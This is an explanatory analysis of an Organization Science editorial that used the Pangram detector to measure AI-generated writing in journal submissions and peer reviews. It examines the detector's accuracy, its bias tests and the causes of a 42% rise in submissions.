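# The Organization Science study of AI writing in journal submissions and peer reviews

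## The journal, the study and the data

On 27 April 2026 four editors of *Organization Science*, an academic journal of management research, published *More Versus Better*, an analysis of how generative AI had affected their journal (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). Like other such journals, it uses peer review, in which other researchers in the field, unpaid and anonymous, advise the editors on whether a submitted paper deserves publication. Gartenberg and colleagues ran text from submissions and reviews dated January 2021 to February 2026 through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text an AI model wrote. They report that submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that the prose became harder to read. By February 2026 most new submissions showed some AI writing, and so did more than 30% of reviews. Editors rejected the papers with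 the most AI writing far more often than the rest. Reviews with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data.

Evidence of this kind is rare because outside researchers usually have to work from published articles or from preprints, which authors post online before any review. Published articles are a poor guide to what authors first submit, because editors select them from a large pool and reviewers have the authors rewrite them, often more than once. If AI writing is scarce in print, authors may seldom use it, or editors may reject most of the papers that contain it, and researchers cannot tell which from published articles alone. They can tell from the journal's internal files, which include the rejected papers. The files also include the reviewers' reports, which most journals do not publish.

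Preprints avoid the first of these problems, but they come with no expert verdict, and an author gives up almost nothing by posting one. Authors submitting to *Organization Science* must certify that no other journal is considering the paper, which delays them from trying elsewhere. Gartenberg and colleagues infer that a submission reflects its authors' belief in its quality. That is fair for someone with one paper to place, but less so for someone with ten, who loses little by letting one wait. To the researchers' knowledge, no journal had previously reported on AI's effects on its review process. Lamar Pierce, the editor-in-chief, recalled in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* that editors elsewhere suspected such effects but "no one had the hard evidence".

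### The journal and the four editors

*Organization Science* publishes research on how organizations and the people in them behave, drawing on psychology, sociology, economics, strategy and several neighbouring fields. Its publisher is INFORMS, the Institute for Operations Research and the Management Sciences, a scholarly association with about 12,500 members. The journal is one of the 24 on the UTD list, which the University of Texas at Dallas uses to rank business schools by research output. Many schools count papers in these journals when deciding on tenure and promotion, so a single acceptance can matter a good deal to a career.

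Pierce is a professor at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) and took over the journal in January 2023. Sharique Hasan of Duke University is one of his deputy editors. Claudine Gartenberg of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania and Alex Murray of the University of Oregon are senior editors. The four make up the journal's AI Task Force, which Hasan chairs. They write that they studied the question for several months, but in the Organization Science newsletter *The March-April 2026 Issue Is Live* (2026), Pierce described producing a full paper within a month, on very little sleep.

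The four are reporting on their own workload, and they had a view of the problem before they examined the data. They are not hostile to AI, however. In *Organization Science Editorial on AI in the Review Process*, which announced the editorial to colleagues, Pierce called the four "avid users of AI in our own work" and said that they were making no judgment about how much use is proper.

### From submission to decision

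Authors submit a paper through ScholarOne, an online system where they enter an abstract of at most 250 words and upload their files. The managing editor, who works at INFORMS, checks the paper for plagiarism and other obvious problems that would stop it there. If it passes, it goes to a deputy editor, a generalist within a broad subfield, who decides whether it should go further and which senior editor should handle it. The senior editor, who knows the topic better, then decides whether to send it to reviewers or reject it. A rejection by an editor before any reviewer has seen the paper is called a desk rejection. Desk rejections took 15 days on average in 2024, according to Organization Science's *A Midsummer Night's Dream Report*.

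A paper that gets past both editors goes to at least two reviewers. Under Organization Science's *Submission Guidelines*, authors may nominate up to three reviewers, and the editors try to use one of them. Pierce reported in *2024 Organization Science Midyear Report!* (2024) that 92% of reviewed papers received three or more reviews. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The guidelines do not blind the editors, who receive the authors' cover letter, and Gartenberg and colleagues allow that an author's identity might sway a decision.

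Each reviewer writes a report and recommends a decision. The senior editor weighs the reports against his or her own reading, then decides whether to accept the paper, reject it, or invite the authors to revise and resubmit it. Papers usually go through this revision before acceptance, and authors have six months to resubmit. In 2024, the mean time to a decision was 72 days for papers that were not desk-rejected (Pierce, *It's the 2024 Organization Science Annual Performance Report!*, 2025).

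Volunteers do all of this work. Gartenberg and colleagues write that the number of deputy editors rose from six to 11 over the period they studied, and active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Organization Science's *Editorial Board* page lists only eight deputy editors besides Pierce and about 50 senior editors, a difference that may be due to turnover.

### The records

The data set consists of 6,957 first submissions by 11,887 authors and 10,389 reviews by 2,519 reviewers, a little over four per reviewer. Revisions do not count as new submissions. Because the files connect each manuscript to its reviews and outcome, the editors could examine whether papers with more AI writing fared worse and whether a review with more AI writing made rejection more likely. They also recorded where each paper's authors worked and how often those authors had submitted to the journal over the previous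 15 years. Their charts of submission numbers and abstract readability go back further, to 2013.

About 4,700 of the 6,957 submissions came after the release of ChatGPT. The other 2,200 or so, from January 2021 to November 2022, serve as a baseline. Hardly any author had a tool that could write an academic abstract in those months, so any AI writing the software detects in these submissions is probably a false positive.

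The way ScholarOne stores files left two gaps in the records. A complete analysis would have needed nearly 20,000 PDFs, but ScholarOne does not allow automated downloads of them, and processing them would have cost another $10,000. The editors therefore scored the abstracts of submissions and checked them against the full text of only 230 papers. For reviews, they used the 79% that reviewers had entered as text and left out those uploaded as PDFs.

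The 21% of reviews they left out, roughly 2,750, may not resemble the rest. Reviewers who use chatbots may be more likely than others to paste their reports into a text box instead of uploading a file, or they may be less likely. The finding that over 30% of reviews show AI writing therefore applies only to reviews entered as text.

### Status, funding and disclosures

*More Versus Better* is an editorial. The journal lists it as received, revised and accepted on the same day, 2 April 2026, so it did not go through the review process it describes. Pierce, the editor-in-chief, could not have published it in his own journal any other way, because the guidelines bar the editor-in-chief from submitting new manuscripts while in office, except editorials on the journal's behalf. The usual arrangement for editors' papers would not have helped much either. The editor-in-chief handles deputy editors'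 submissions and the deputies handle senior editors' submissions, but this paper had authors at all three levels.

Gartenberg and colleagues mention "reviews" they received while preparing the paper, nearly all of which questioned whether their measures capture writing quality. At least four of the eight people they thank by name for comments have a tie to the journal or its publisher. Andrew Nelson is a deputy editor, Seth Carnahan sits on the editorial review board and Shirley Tang is a promotion and outreach editor. Matthew Walls was director of publications at INFORMS when Pierce was appointed, according to WashU. As far as the record shows, nobody had the power to delay the paper until the authors ran another test.

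Two authors funded the study with university research funds, Hasan from Duke and Gartenberg from Wharton. Pangram's makers contributed research credits and technical support. They have an interest in a study that treats their detector as reliable, and nearly every finding depends on that detector, so evidence of its accuracy has to come from an independent source.

The authors also disclose their own use of AI. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to help write the scripts that merged the data, calculated readability, sent texts to Pangram and split manuscripts into sections. It also helped with the statistical code, particularly for the figures. The authors say they reviewed all of this code. They used the chatbot Claude to outline the discussion section and smooth awkward phrasing, and Grammarly for limited copyediting. Pangram gave the finished editorial a score of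 8.8%, which classes it as human writing. The authors attribute much of that score to an AI-drafted passage defining the readability measures.

The underlying records are confidential. The editors publish only aggregate results, in line with INFORMS policy, and Pangram deleted the texts after scoring them. INFORMS's lawyers confirmed that the project complied with the publisher's privacy policy, and Duke's ethics board ruled that it was not human subjects research because its purpose was institutional improvement. Outsiders can check the published tables against one another and look for the same patterns at other journals, but they cannot run a different detector on the same abstracts or reread the rejected papers. This is a real limitation because the study's main instrument is software that will soon be out of date.

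### Four statistical terms

Many of the study's results appear as regression tables, and a reader needs four terms to follow them.

A **standard deviation** (SD) measures how widely values spread around their average. The editors use it to put scores with different units on one scale. For example, they report that Flesch Reading Ease, a readability score based on sentence length and syllables per word, was 1.28 SD lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a text from the middle of the range to about the bottom tenth.

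A regression predicts an outcome from several characteristics at once. The **regression coefficient** of one characteristic is the change in the prediction when that characteristic rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Pangram gives each text an AI score from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated), and in the editors' simplest regression on desk rejection, the coefficient on this score is 0.299. For a paper of average readability, the predicted chance of desk rejection is 38.5% at a score of 0, about 53% at 0.5, and 68.4% at 1, which is 29.9 percentage points higher than at 0. The coefficient describes a difference between papers and doesn't show that a given paper would have done better if its authors had written it without AI.

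The **standard error** indicates how far a coefficient might be off by chance alone. The coefficient of 0.299 has a standard error of 0.035. By a common rule of thumb, the plausible range extends two standard errors either side, from about 0.23 to 0.37. Zero is well outside that range, which is what researchers mean when they call a result statistically significant. By contrast, the coefficient relating a review's AI score to its attention to clarity is −0.016, with a standard error of 0.104, so the true value could easily be zero. The editors also adjust their standard errors on desk rejection because decisions by the same editor, or in the same quarter, are likely to resemble each other, and similar decisions carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

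**Fixed effects** give each group its own baseline, so that the regression compares cases only within a group. To test whether AI changes what reviewers write about, the editors include fixed effects for the manuscript, which compare reviews of the same paper, and for the reviewer, which compare reports by the same person. The result therefore can't be explained by a reviewer's constant interest in theory or by a paper that contains a lot of it. Fixed effects cannot remove the influence of anything that changes from one report to the next. A reviewer who uses a chatbot in a busy week has probably also read the paper in a hurry, and the estimate for the AI score will combine the effects of both.

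## How software estimated the amount of AI writing

The editors estimated AI writing with Pangram, a classifier, which learns from labelled examples how to sort new texts. They used version 3.1, which the company of the same name released on 16 January 2026. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the company's model card (a technical summary), describes a neural network of the kind that runs chatbots. The company retrained this network to estimate how much AI went into a text instead of predicting the next word.

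### From text to score

Earlier detectors, including Pangram's, labelled a text either "human" or "AI", and Pangram gave most texts a score very close to 0 or 1. Much chatbot use fits neither label. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to change the user's own text. It introduces the method that Pangram has used since version 3.0, which estimates how heavily AI has edited a text.

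To create training examples, they took human texts from before 2022 and had AI models edit them, with instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to rewriting everything. They could then compare the two versions of each text to measure how much the editing had changed it. In one variant of the method, they converted each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and calculated the distance between the two. They scored distances of 0.03 or less as 0 (human writing) and distances of 0.15 or more as 1 (fully AI-generated). Distances in between got proportionate scores, so 0.09 became 0.5. They then trained the detector to predict this score from the edited text alone, since in practice nobody has the original to compare.

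They also checked the measure against human judgment. Three people with long exposure to AI writing read 100 pairs of AI edits, each pair based on the same passage, and picked the heavier edit in each. Agreement among the three readers and the measure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is decent, but it leaves room for dispute about which of two texts AI has changed more.

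Pangram can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it divides a long document into windows and scores each one separately. Gartenberg and colleagues put the window length at about 400 words. For full manuscripts, the editors averaged the window scores, giving longer windows more weight. If five of a paper's 20 equally long windows score 0.9 and the other 15 score 0.05, the average is about 0.26, close to the quarter of the paper that AI appears to have written. An abstract of at most 250 words fits into a single window, so its score is not an average and does not measure the share of the text written by AI.

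Within one window, the score mixes the amount of AI editing with the detector's uncertainty about it. Thai and colleagues divided the scale into four, five or six levels of AI involvement. The detector gives each level a probability, and the score is the average of the levels' values, weighted by those probabilities:

score = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

Here p is the probability of a level and m is the value at its midpoint. Pangram 3.1 also uses levels, but Emi and colleagues do not publish how many. A simplified example has four levels with the values 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. If the detector gives an abstract an 80% probability of being at the ⅓ level and a 20% probability of being at the ⅔ level, the score is 0.8 × ⅓ + 0.2 × ⅔ = 0.4. An abstract with a 60% probability of being fully human and a 40% probability of being fully AI-generated gets the same score, since 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

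A score of 0.4 does not mean that AI wrote 40% of the words. Often no such percentage exists, because when a chatbot paraphrases an author's draft, both have contributed to every sentence. Thai and colleagues also found that the score fell by 0.33 on average when people revised AI drafts. A middling score may therefore come from a human draft that AI polished or from an AI draft that the author reworked.

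### The four bands

The editors use the score itself in most of their regressions, but they also sort abstracts into four bands of AI use. Below 15%, they assume the authors used little or no AI in writing. They describe 15–30% as "collaborative" use, in which the researcher still does most of the creative work. Between 30% and 70%, in their view, authors have given AI substantially more control. They regard text above 70% as primarily or heavily written by AI.

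They call these lines judgment calls and report similar findings with other divisions, but their appendix does not include those results. Two of the lines are close to cut-offs that other researchers used in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026). That paper applies an open version of the EditLens detector and treats scores below 0.16 as human, 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited, and above 0.63 as AI-generated. The match is only approximate because that detector is a different model from Pangram 3.1. The 30% line, above which papers did worse with the editors, has no counterpart there.

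The editors also describe creative effort and control, which concern how a paper came about and can't be determined by Pangram, since it measures wording. Emi and colleagues define light and moderate assistance without regard to who thought of the argument. Light assistance covers translation and changes to spelling, phrasing and readability. Moderate assistance means that AI may have rewritten significant portions or added content of its own.

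### Tests of the detector's accuracy

Pangram's engineers adjusted version 3.1 of the detector to make it five times less likely to mistake human text for AI text (a false positive) than to mistake AI text for human text (a false negative). Where AI text is common, the detector should therefore tend to undercount it.

In Pangram's own tests, its detector misclassified 0.03% of 62,971 human-written English academic texts (about 19). The rate was 0.05% for biomedical papers and 3.5% for poetry. The detector missed almost none of 48,443 AI-written academic texts. The editors also cite 99.84% accuracy on human writing, a figure Pangram gives for essays. The detector labeled most of the remaining 0.16% "lightly AI-assisted".

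For independent evidence, the editors rely on *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* by Jabarian and Imas (2025), two economists at the University of Chicago. They set a limit on false positives and checked which commercial and open-source detectors could meet it. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. Open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human texts, according to a summary of the same title from the university's Becker Friedman Institute (BFI, 2025). Gartenberg and colleagues quote a false-positive rate for Pangram of under 0.1%, and false-negative rates of 0.45% to 3.8% on text from four AI models.

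Jabarian and Imas tested an older version of Pangram, from before the company began scoring degrees of editing. Their results are good evidence that it can separate human text from fully AI-generated text, but they provide little evidence about scores in the middle of the scale.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) later tested one of the newer versions, 3.1, on essays from applicants to an American public policy programme. It labelled at most 0.1% of essays as AI in each of the three admissions cycles before applicants could plausibly have used ChatGPT. When they also counted essays labelled "mixed", the rate rose to between 1.4% and 2.8%.

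In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group, tested version 3.3.2 of Pangram on 495 passages that bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had written before 2022. Pangram classed none of them as AI, and it detected all 297 passages that AI models wrote from a short, plain prompt. According to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram also made no mistakes on 200 human texts from a collection that includes research abstracts. But these samples are small. Epoch AI's had 165 scientific passages, and no errors in 165 is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 2%.

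*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Notre Dame, reports the test closest to the editors' use. The researchers ran version 3.2 on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. None of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15 scored 0.5 or more. After an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, improved the prose of the same abstracts, 64% of those from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25 reached 0.5. When Gemini instead wrote new abstracts from the body of each article, about 97% reached 0.5 in both periods.

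Authors can therefore get a high score by writing an abstract themselves and asking a chatbot to improve it. Karr and colleagues did not test grammar corrections alone, which might raise the score much less. Their results also suggest that the detector's scores track the amount of editing only roughly, since many rewritten abstracts stayed below 0.5. Similarly, *SnapJudge* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.65 between an open EditLens model's scores and the amount of editing across four collections of AI-edited text. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering.

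Deliberate rewriting can defeat detectors, as Karr and colleagues confirmed for Pangram, so any count will miss some authors who disguise their use of AI. Counts may also miss text from new AI models. When Pangram released version 3.3, it acknowledged that its detector had classed some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. The editors write that their version of Pangram came after releases such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but the most recent Anthropic model on the 3.1 model card is Opus 4.5. Their figures for the last month or two may therefore be too low.

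### Errors on the journal's own abstracts

A detector's error rate on benchmark texts may not hold for other kinds of writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an open Pangram model with a cut-off that produced 1% false positives on benchmark texts, but the rate was 4.5% on older English-only web pages. A better test uses human texts from the same source as the texts under study, and *Organization Science* has about two years of such human texts.

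The editors chart the four bands over time and attribute the few high scores before ChatGPT to "idiosyncratic noise". They do not publish an error rate, but readers can calculate one from two of their tables. The appendix by Gartenberg and colleagues gives the share of all 6,737 scored abstracts in each band. (Another 220 submissions have no score, and the editors do not explain why.) A table in the main article counts the 4,715 abstracts that arrived after ChatGPT's release. That leaves 2,022 from before then, the same number that the editors used in a separate test.

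| AI-use band | All scored abstracts | After ChatGPT | Before ChatGPT (calculated) | Share of pre-ChatGPT abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | about 4,669 | 2,754 | about 1,915 | about 95% |
| 15–30% | about 869 | 771 | about 98 | about 5% |
| 30–70% | about 728 | 717 | about 11 | about 0.5% |
| Above 70% | about 472 | 473 | 0 or 1 | under 0.1% |

The appendix rounds its percentages, so each number calculated from them could be off by about three papers, but this does not change the pattern. About one human abstract in 20 scored between 15% and 30%, about one in 200 scored between 30% and 70%, and at most one abstract scored above 70%.

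The 15–30% band is therefore noisy, unlike the bands above it. If human abstracts were spread across the bands in the same proportions after ChatGPT as before, about 140 of the 771 papers in the 15–30% band, nearly a fifth, would have abstracts with no AI writing. So would about 15 of the 717 papers in the 30–70% band and one or two of the 473 above 70%. The estimate of 140 is high because it treats every abstract below 15% as purely human. It also assumes that human authors still write as they did in 2022, which may not be true of people who now read a lot of AI prose.

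This noise hardly affects the finding that most submissions in February 2026 showed some AI writing. If slightly fewer than half of the abstracts scored below 15%, human-written abstracts would make up only two or three percentage points of the rest. The noise matters more for the editors' description of the 15–30% band as collaborative use, because a sizeable minority of those authors may not have used AI.

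The calculation also shows that the 99.84% accuracy figure does not apply to the bands. More than 5% of the pre-ChatGPT abstracts scored 15% or higher, which is over 30 times the company's 0.16% error rate for essays. The company based that rate on texts that got the wrong label, and an abstract can probably score a little over 15% and still be labeled "human-written".

### The test for bias against non-native writers

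In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues found that the detectors of the time were more likely to misclassify non-native writers' work as AI. Emi and colleagues report that Pangram 3.1 classed all 91 non-native texts in that paper's test set as human. This is weak evidence because, as Emi and colleagues warn, developers can easily train on a test set once it is public.

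The editors' own test is more convincing. They have no record of authors' first languages, so they use the location of each author's employer. They classify a team as non-native-English if all its members work at institutions outside the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, South Africa and New Zealand. The label is crude, since it includes a British scholar writing alone in Paris but excludes a Chinese scholar writing alone in Chicago.

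Among the 2,022 pre-ChatGPT abstracts, non-native-English teams scored 0.003 lower than other teams on average, with a standard error of 0.003. Two standard errors on either side give a plausible range of −0.009 to 0.003, which excludes a bias of even one percentage point against these teams. After ChatGPT's release, their average score rose by 0.063 more than that of other teams, and their share of abstracts above 70% rose by 3.7 percentage points more. Because the detector had scored the two groups' human writing about the same, the most likely explanation is that non-native-English teams used AI more. Isley and colleagues, who mainly used another detector, GPTZero, also found no sign that it misclassified international applicants' essays more often.

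The test cannot establish whether equal amounts of help produce equal scores. An author who drafts an abstract in Korean and has a chatbot translate it may score higher than a native English speaker who drafts in English, even if both contributed equally to the paper. That difference is legitimate in a comparison of how much AI writing the two groups submit, but it is misleading if readers take the score as a measure of how much of the work the authors did themselves.

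### Abstracts and full manuscripts

To find out whether an abstract's score represents the whole paper, the editors selected about 230 manuscripts: 104 with abstract scores below 30%, 49 between 30% and 70%, and 77 above 70%. They scored each manuscript's introduction, theory, methods, results, discussion and conclusion separately.

The 77 heavily AI-written abstracts had an average score of 0.955, and their papers scored high in every section. Scores were highest in the introduction, theory, discussion and conclusion, which consist mostly of argument, but AI writing was also common in methods and results. Some papers with low-scoring abstracts had high-scoring bodies, and some with high-scoring abstracts had much less AI writing in the body. The editors conclude that abstracts are a reasonable guide to AI writing in the journal's submissions as a whole, but not in any particular paper.

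They also write that papers with low and medium abstract scores had high levels of AI writing throughout. If so, a count based on abstracts misses many authors who use AI for the body of a paper but write the abstract themselves. The sample cannot show how many, because the editors chose more papers with high scores. It covers about 16% of abstracts scoring above 70% and about 2% of those scoring below 30%.

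The 104 low-scoring papers are also not typical of their group. Their abstracts averaged 0.123, compared with about 0.05 for all abstracts below 30%. The second figure is a rough calculation from the overall mean, the size of each band and the sample's averages for the higher bands. An author whose abstract scores 0.123 may well be more likely to have used AI elsewhere in the paper than one whose abstract scores 0.02. A random sample of low-scoring papers would have given a better estimate.

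Abstracts from before ChatGPT provide an error rate for abstracts, but the editors publish no scores for individual sections of manuscripts from those years. Emi and colleagues warn that dense equations and formulaic writing are more likely to produce false positives. Methods and results sections can contain a lot of both, so some of the text that Pangram labeled as AI-written in these sections may have been written by humans.

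### Ideas, code and analysis

Pangram scores only the prose, and Gartenberg and colleagues note that it cannot detect AI use in tasks such as background research or coding. Their own article counts as human writing, although AI helped with the code behind its results. A management researcher could have AI propose the hypotheses, clean the data and run the regressions, then write the paper without AI, and the paper could still score in the lowest band.

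*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) separates the source of a text's ideas from the source of its prose. On documents that combined AI ideas with human prose, a later version of Pangram, 4.1, correctly classed the prose as human 96% of the time. An accurate prose detector will therefore usually miss AI's contribution to such a paper. A paper could also score close to 1 if a researcher did all the thinking and analysis but had AI rewrite the text. The rise in AI scores at *Organization Science* is evidence that authors changed how they write their papers. Their use of AI for the research itself may have grown much faster or much more slowly than their use of it for writing.

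## What the 42% rise in submissions measures

*Organization Science* received 42% more first submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues label the earlier period "before ChatGPT, but after peak-COVID", but 12 of its 23 months fall after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

If AI had already increased submissions in 2023, the baseline is too high and the rise since ChatGPT's release is larger than 42%. If submissions dipped that year for reasons unrelated to AI, the rise is smaller than 42%. The baseline dates may also be a misprint. The period from January 2021 to November 2022 is also 23 months long, ends with ChatGPT's release, and is the baseline the editors use for their AI scores.

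The editors chart monthly submissions but do not publish the numbers, so readers cannot rerun the comparison with other dates. They can check it roughly using the counts of scored abstracts. The journal received 2,022 of these in the 23 months before ChatGPT's release (88 a month) and 4,715 in the 39 months after it (121 a month), a rise of 38%. Depending on when the 220 submissions without a score arrived, the rise could be anywhere from 24% to 44%. A result slightly below 42% makes sense because the 39 months include all of 2023, before the 22% rise in initial submissions that Pierce reports for 2024.

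The 22% figure also helps show when submissions rose. If the printed periods are right, and the journal received about as many papers in 2022 as in 2023, submissions in 2025 must have been about 60% above the 2023 level and a third above the 2024 level. Most of the growth would then have come more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

### Growth before ChatGPT

Submissions had been rising for years. *From the Editor*, a 2015 note in the journal, reported 765 new submissions in a year, about 64 a month, after a "steady increase." INFORMS (2022) reported 50% growth under Gautam Ahuja, Pierce's predecessor, who became editor-in-chief in January 2017.

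Growth of 50% in about five and a half years is roughly 7.5% a year. The editors' two periods start two years apart, so the same pace would have produced a rise of about 16% between them without any chatbots. Calculated from the 2015 figure, growth up to 2021–22 was slower, at 5% or 6% a year, which would have produced a rise of 10% to 13%. Ordinary growth could therefore account for about a quarter to two-fifths of the 42% rise. Both rates may be higher than in normal years because they include a jump in submissions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

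Gartenberg and colleagues put the rise in submissions during the pandemic at 20%, "half the size of the AI effect". Their comparison assumes that AI caused the whole 42% rise. The pandemic rise is also evidence that submissions can increase by a fifth without a change in authors' writing tools.

### How the mix of submissions changed

AI writing became more common in submissions as their number grew. The table shows the average number of scored abstracts per month in each AI-use band, using published counts for the period after ChatGPT's release and calculated counts for the period before it.

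| AI-use band | Per month before ChatGPT | Per month after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 83 | 71 |
| 15–30% | 4 | 20 |
| 30–70% | 0.5 | 18 |
| Above 70% | 0 | 12 |
| All | 88 | 121 |

Submissions with little AI writing fell by about 15%. The other three bands together grew by about 45 papers a month, more than the total rise of 33. *Time for slow philosophy*, an essay on academic publishing, therefore attributes "over 100%" of the increase to AI-generated content. Some papers in the 15–30% band are probably false positives.

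The editors write that "heavily AI-generated" submissions account for nearly all of the rise. On these averages, that is true only if "heavily" means any score above 30%. The monthly average rose by 30 papers for scores above 30%, but by 12 for scores above 70%, which is a little over a third of the total rise.

Averages over 39 months understate how far the mix had shifted by February 2026, when most abstracts scored 15% or higher. The editors show the monthly shares only in a chart, and readers have taken slightly different numbers from it. In the World Bank's *Weekly links July 31*, economist David McKenzie put the share with little AI writing at under 40% and the share written mostly by AI at about a quarter. The blog post *Easy is Overrated* put the share with little AI writing closer to 30%.

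The 42% measures the rise in submission volume, but some news reports presented it as a measure of AI use. A story from the news agency PTI in Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026) said that the use of AI in submissions had "jumped up 42 per cent". Telecomlive made the same mistake in its headline, *AI use in scientific submissions to major academic journal up by 42%*. WashU reported the figure correctly, and the PTI story itself later quotes the editors' correct sentence about submission volume.

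AI use grew by far more than 42%. The average AI score of abstracts rose from about 0.02 before ChatGPT to about 0.21 after it, judging from the overall average of 0.154 in Gartenberg and colleagues' appendix. A percentage increase would mean little because the starting score is mostly detector noise.

### Extra papers and papers that would have come anyway

The journal received more papers, and more of them contained AI writing. The increase in AI writing did not necessarily cause the increase in submissions.

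Suppose a journal that used to receive 100 papers now receives 142. Of these, 60 show little AI writing and 82 show more. Some of the 82 exist only because AI made them quicker to write. The rest would have been submitted anyway, but their authors now use AI for the prose. The editors can't tell how many of the 82 belong to each group, because nobody can observe how many papers the journal would have received without AI. The table gives four possibilities.

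| Papers that would have arrived without AI | Of these, papers now written with AI | Extra papers that exist because of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 52 |
| 100 | 40 | 42 |
| 120 | 60 | 22 |
| 142 | 82 | 0 |

Every row has the same total of 142 papers, 60 of them with little AI writing. If 100 papers would have arrived without AI, AI caused the whole rise. If 142 would have arrived anyway, AI caused none of it, and the journal grew for some other reason, such as a better reputation, while most of its authors took up chatbots. If submissions would have fallen to 90 without AI, AI added 52 papers, which is more than the whole rise of 42.

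Growth in the AI bands at *Organization Science* also cannot measure how many extra papers AI produced. The fall in papers with little AI writing strongly suggests that many authors who would have submitted anyway switched to writing with AI. Each switch adds to the AI bands without adding to total submissions.

The example also assumes that all 60 papers with little AI writing would exist without AI, although AI may have done the analysis for some of them.

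Submissions can also rise without authors running more studies. In the University of Oregon's *The AI Deluge Upending Academia*, Murray pointed out that authors under pressure to publish have a reason to split a five-study article into two or three papers, and that AI makes this more efficient.

Comparing authors would be more informative than looking at the totals. The editors have 15 years of submission histories, so they could check whether authors who started writing with AI went on to submit more often than similar authors who did not. They report no such test. It would not prove that AI caused the extra submissions, because someone with several nearly finished projects may take up AI for that reason, but it would show whether the extra papers came from people who use AI.

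Such a test would have to allow for changes in team size. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found that research output per author had increased since November 2022, mostly because teams had grown. If five people write a paper instead of two, three more people can list it as a publication, but the journal still receives one submission.

In economics, AI writing seems to have spread faster than submissions grew. In *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) found AI writing in 25–50% of working papers by summer 2026, but smaller changes in the submission data he could obtain.

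### Other explanations for the rise

Gartenberg and colleagues name three other possible causes: authors clearing a backlog of work, scholars becoming more productive, and the journal's reputation improving. They argue against these by pointing to a change in the mix of submissions. If a better reputation had attracted more papers of the usual kind, the number with little AI writing should have risen too, but it fell.

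This argument would be strong if few authors had used AI. But when most authors write with it, the number of papers with little AI writing can fall even while a journal becomes more popular. In the example, that number falls from 100 to 60 in every case, including the one where AI caused none of the growth.

The editors also vary in how strongly they attribute the increase to AI. They write that the chart of the four bands "suggests" AI drove it. Their introduction attributes the rise primarily to AI and rules out growth in the field and reputation as the main cause. In *More Versus Better, Part III*, an Organization Science essay published about two weeks later, they call their analyses "unambiguous" on the point.

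Reputation deserves more attention than the editors give it, because the journal changed considerably in the same period. Pierce took over as editor-in-chief a month after ChatGPT's release. *Organization Science in 2023*, a message to colleagues about his plans, promised faster reviews with fewer rounds and asked them to consider the journal for their best work. By the summer, Pierce reported that the number of papers under review for more than 120 days had dropped from 32 to two.

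The journal's impact factor, which measures how often researchers cite its recent articles, rose from 4.1 for 2022 to 4.9 for 2023. It reached 5.4 for 2024, according to INFORMS (2025). The journal also set up an account on the Chinese platform WeChat, and the account had over a thousand subscribers by mid-2024.

In mid-2024, Pierce had a different explanation for the growth. First submissions were 22% higher than in the same period of 2023, and he wrote in the Organization Science report that he hoped this reflected authors' recognition of a "fast and fair process". Editors have reason to be positive in a newsletter, and he did not yet have any AI scores, but he knew the journal well and found reputation a plausible cause.

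Other evidence suggests that reputation doesn't explain the whole increase. The editors say that many journals have seen substantial increases. A journal that becomes more attractive draws papers away from its rivals, so one journal's success cannot explain growth at all of them. AI would also explain the likely acceleration in 2025 somewhat better than reforms that began in 2023, although authors may take a year or two to respond to a journal's improvement.

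A pandemic backlog is a weaker explanation for the rise. Delayed papers should have arrived in a burst and then tapered off, but submissions were probably still climbing three years later. Higher productivity is hardly a separate explanation from AI, since AI may have made scholars more productive. Growth in the number of researchers remains a possible explanation, and the editors note that this growth has been especially fast at schools in mainland China and Hong Kong.

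AI probably caused a substantial part of the rise. The increase is well above the earlier trend, and AI makes writing easier, so authors can produce more papers. The editors' comparison of schools by publication incentives also offers some support. But this evidence doesn't measure AI's contribution, which could be well below 42%.

### The load on editors

The published tables also allow an estimate of where the extra work fell. Editors desk-rejected about 30 papers a month before ChatGPT and about 57 a month afterwards, nearly twice as many. The number they sent to reviewers rose by only about a tenth, from about 58 a month to about 63.

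Organization Science expanded its editorial team to 11 deputy editors and about 60 active senior editors, which kept the average load steady for deputy editors and reviewers and reduced it for senior editors, according to Gartenberg and colleagues. But some deputy editors handle more than 250 papers a year, about one every working day. If the 11 deputy editors split 121 papers a month equally, each would handle about 130 a year.

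AI does not explain all of this expansion. The number of senior editors doubled while submissions rose by 42%, so part of the increase reduced each editor's load, which also helps with the faster decisions Pierce had promised. But in the mid-2024 report he wrote that the journal was adding senior editors to cope with the additional papers, and that he had already handled 21 papers himself that year and hoped not to double that number.

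In their later essay for Organization Science, the four editors describe the harm as lost attention. An editor who spends an hour writing a desk rejection cannot spend that hour helping the author of a promising paper improve it. The near-doubling of desk rejections may overstate the increase in hopeless papers, because editors with more to read and a limited supply of reviewers may reject borderline papers they would have sent out for review in 2021.

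## Whether the writing got worse

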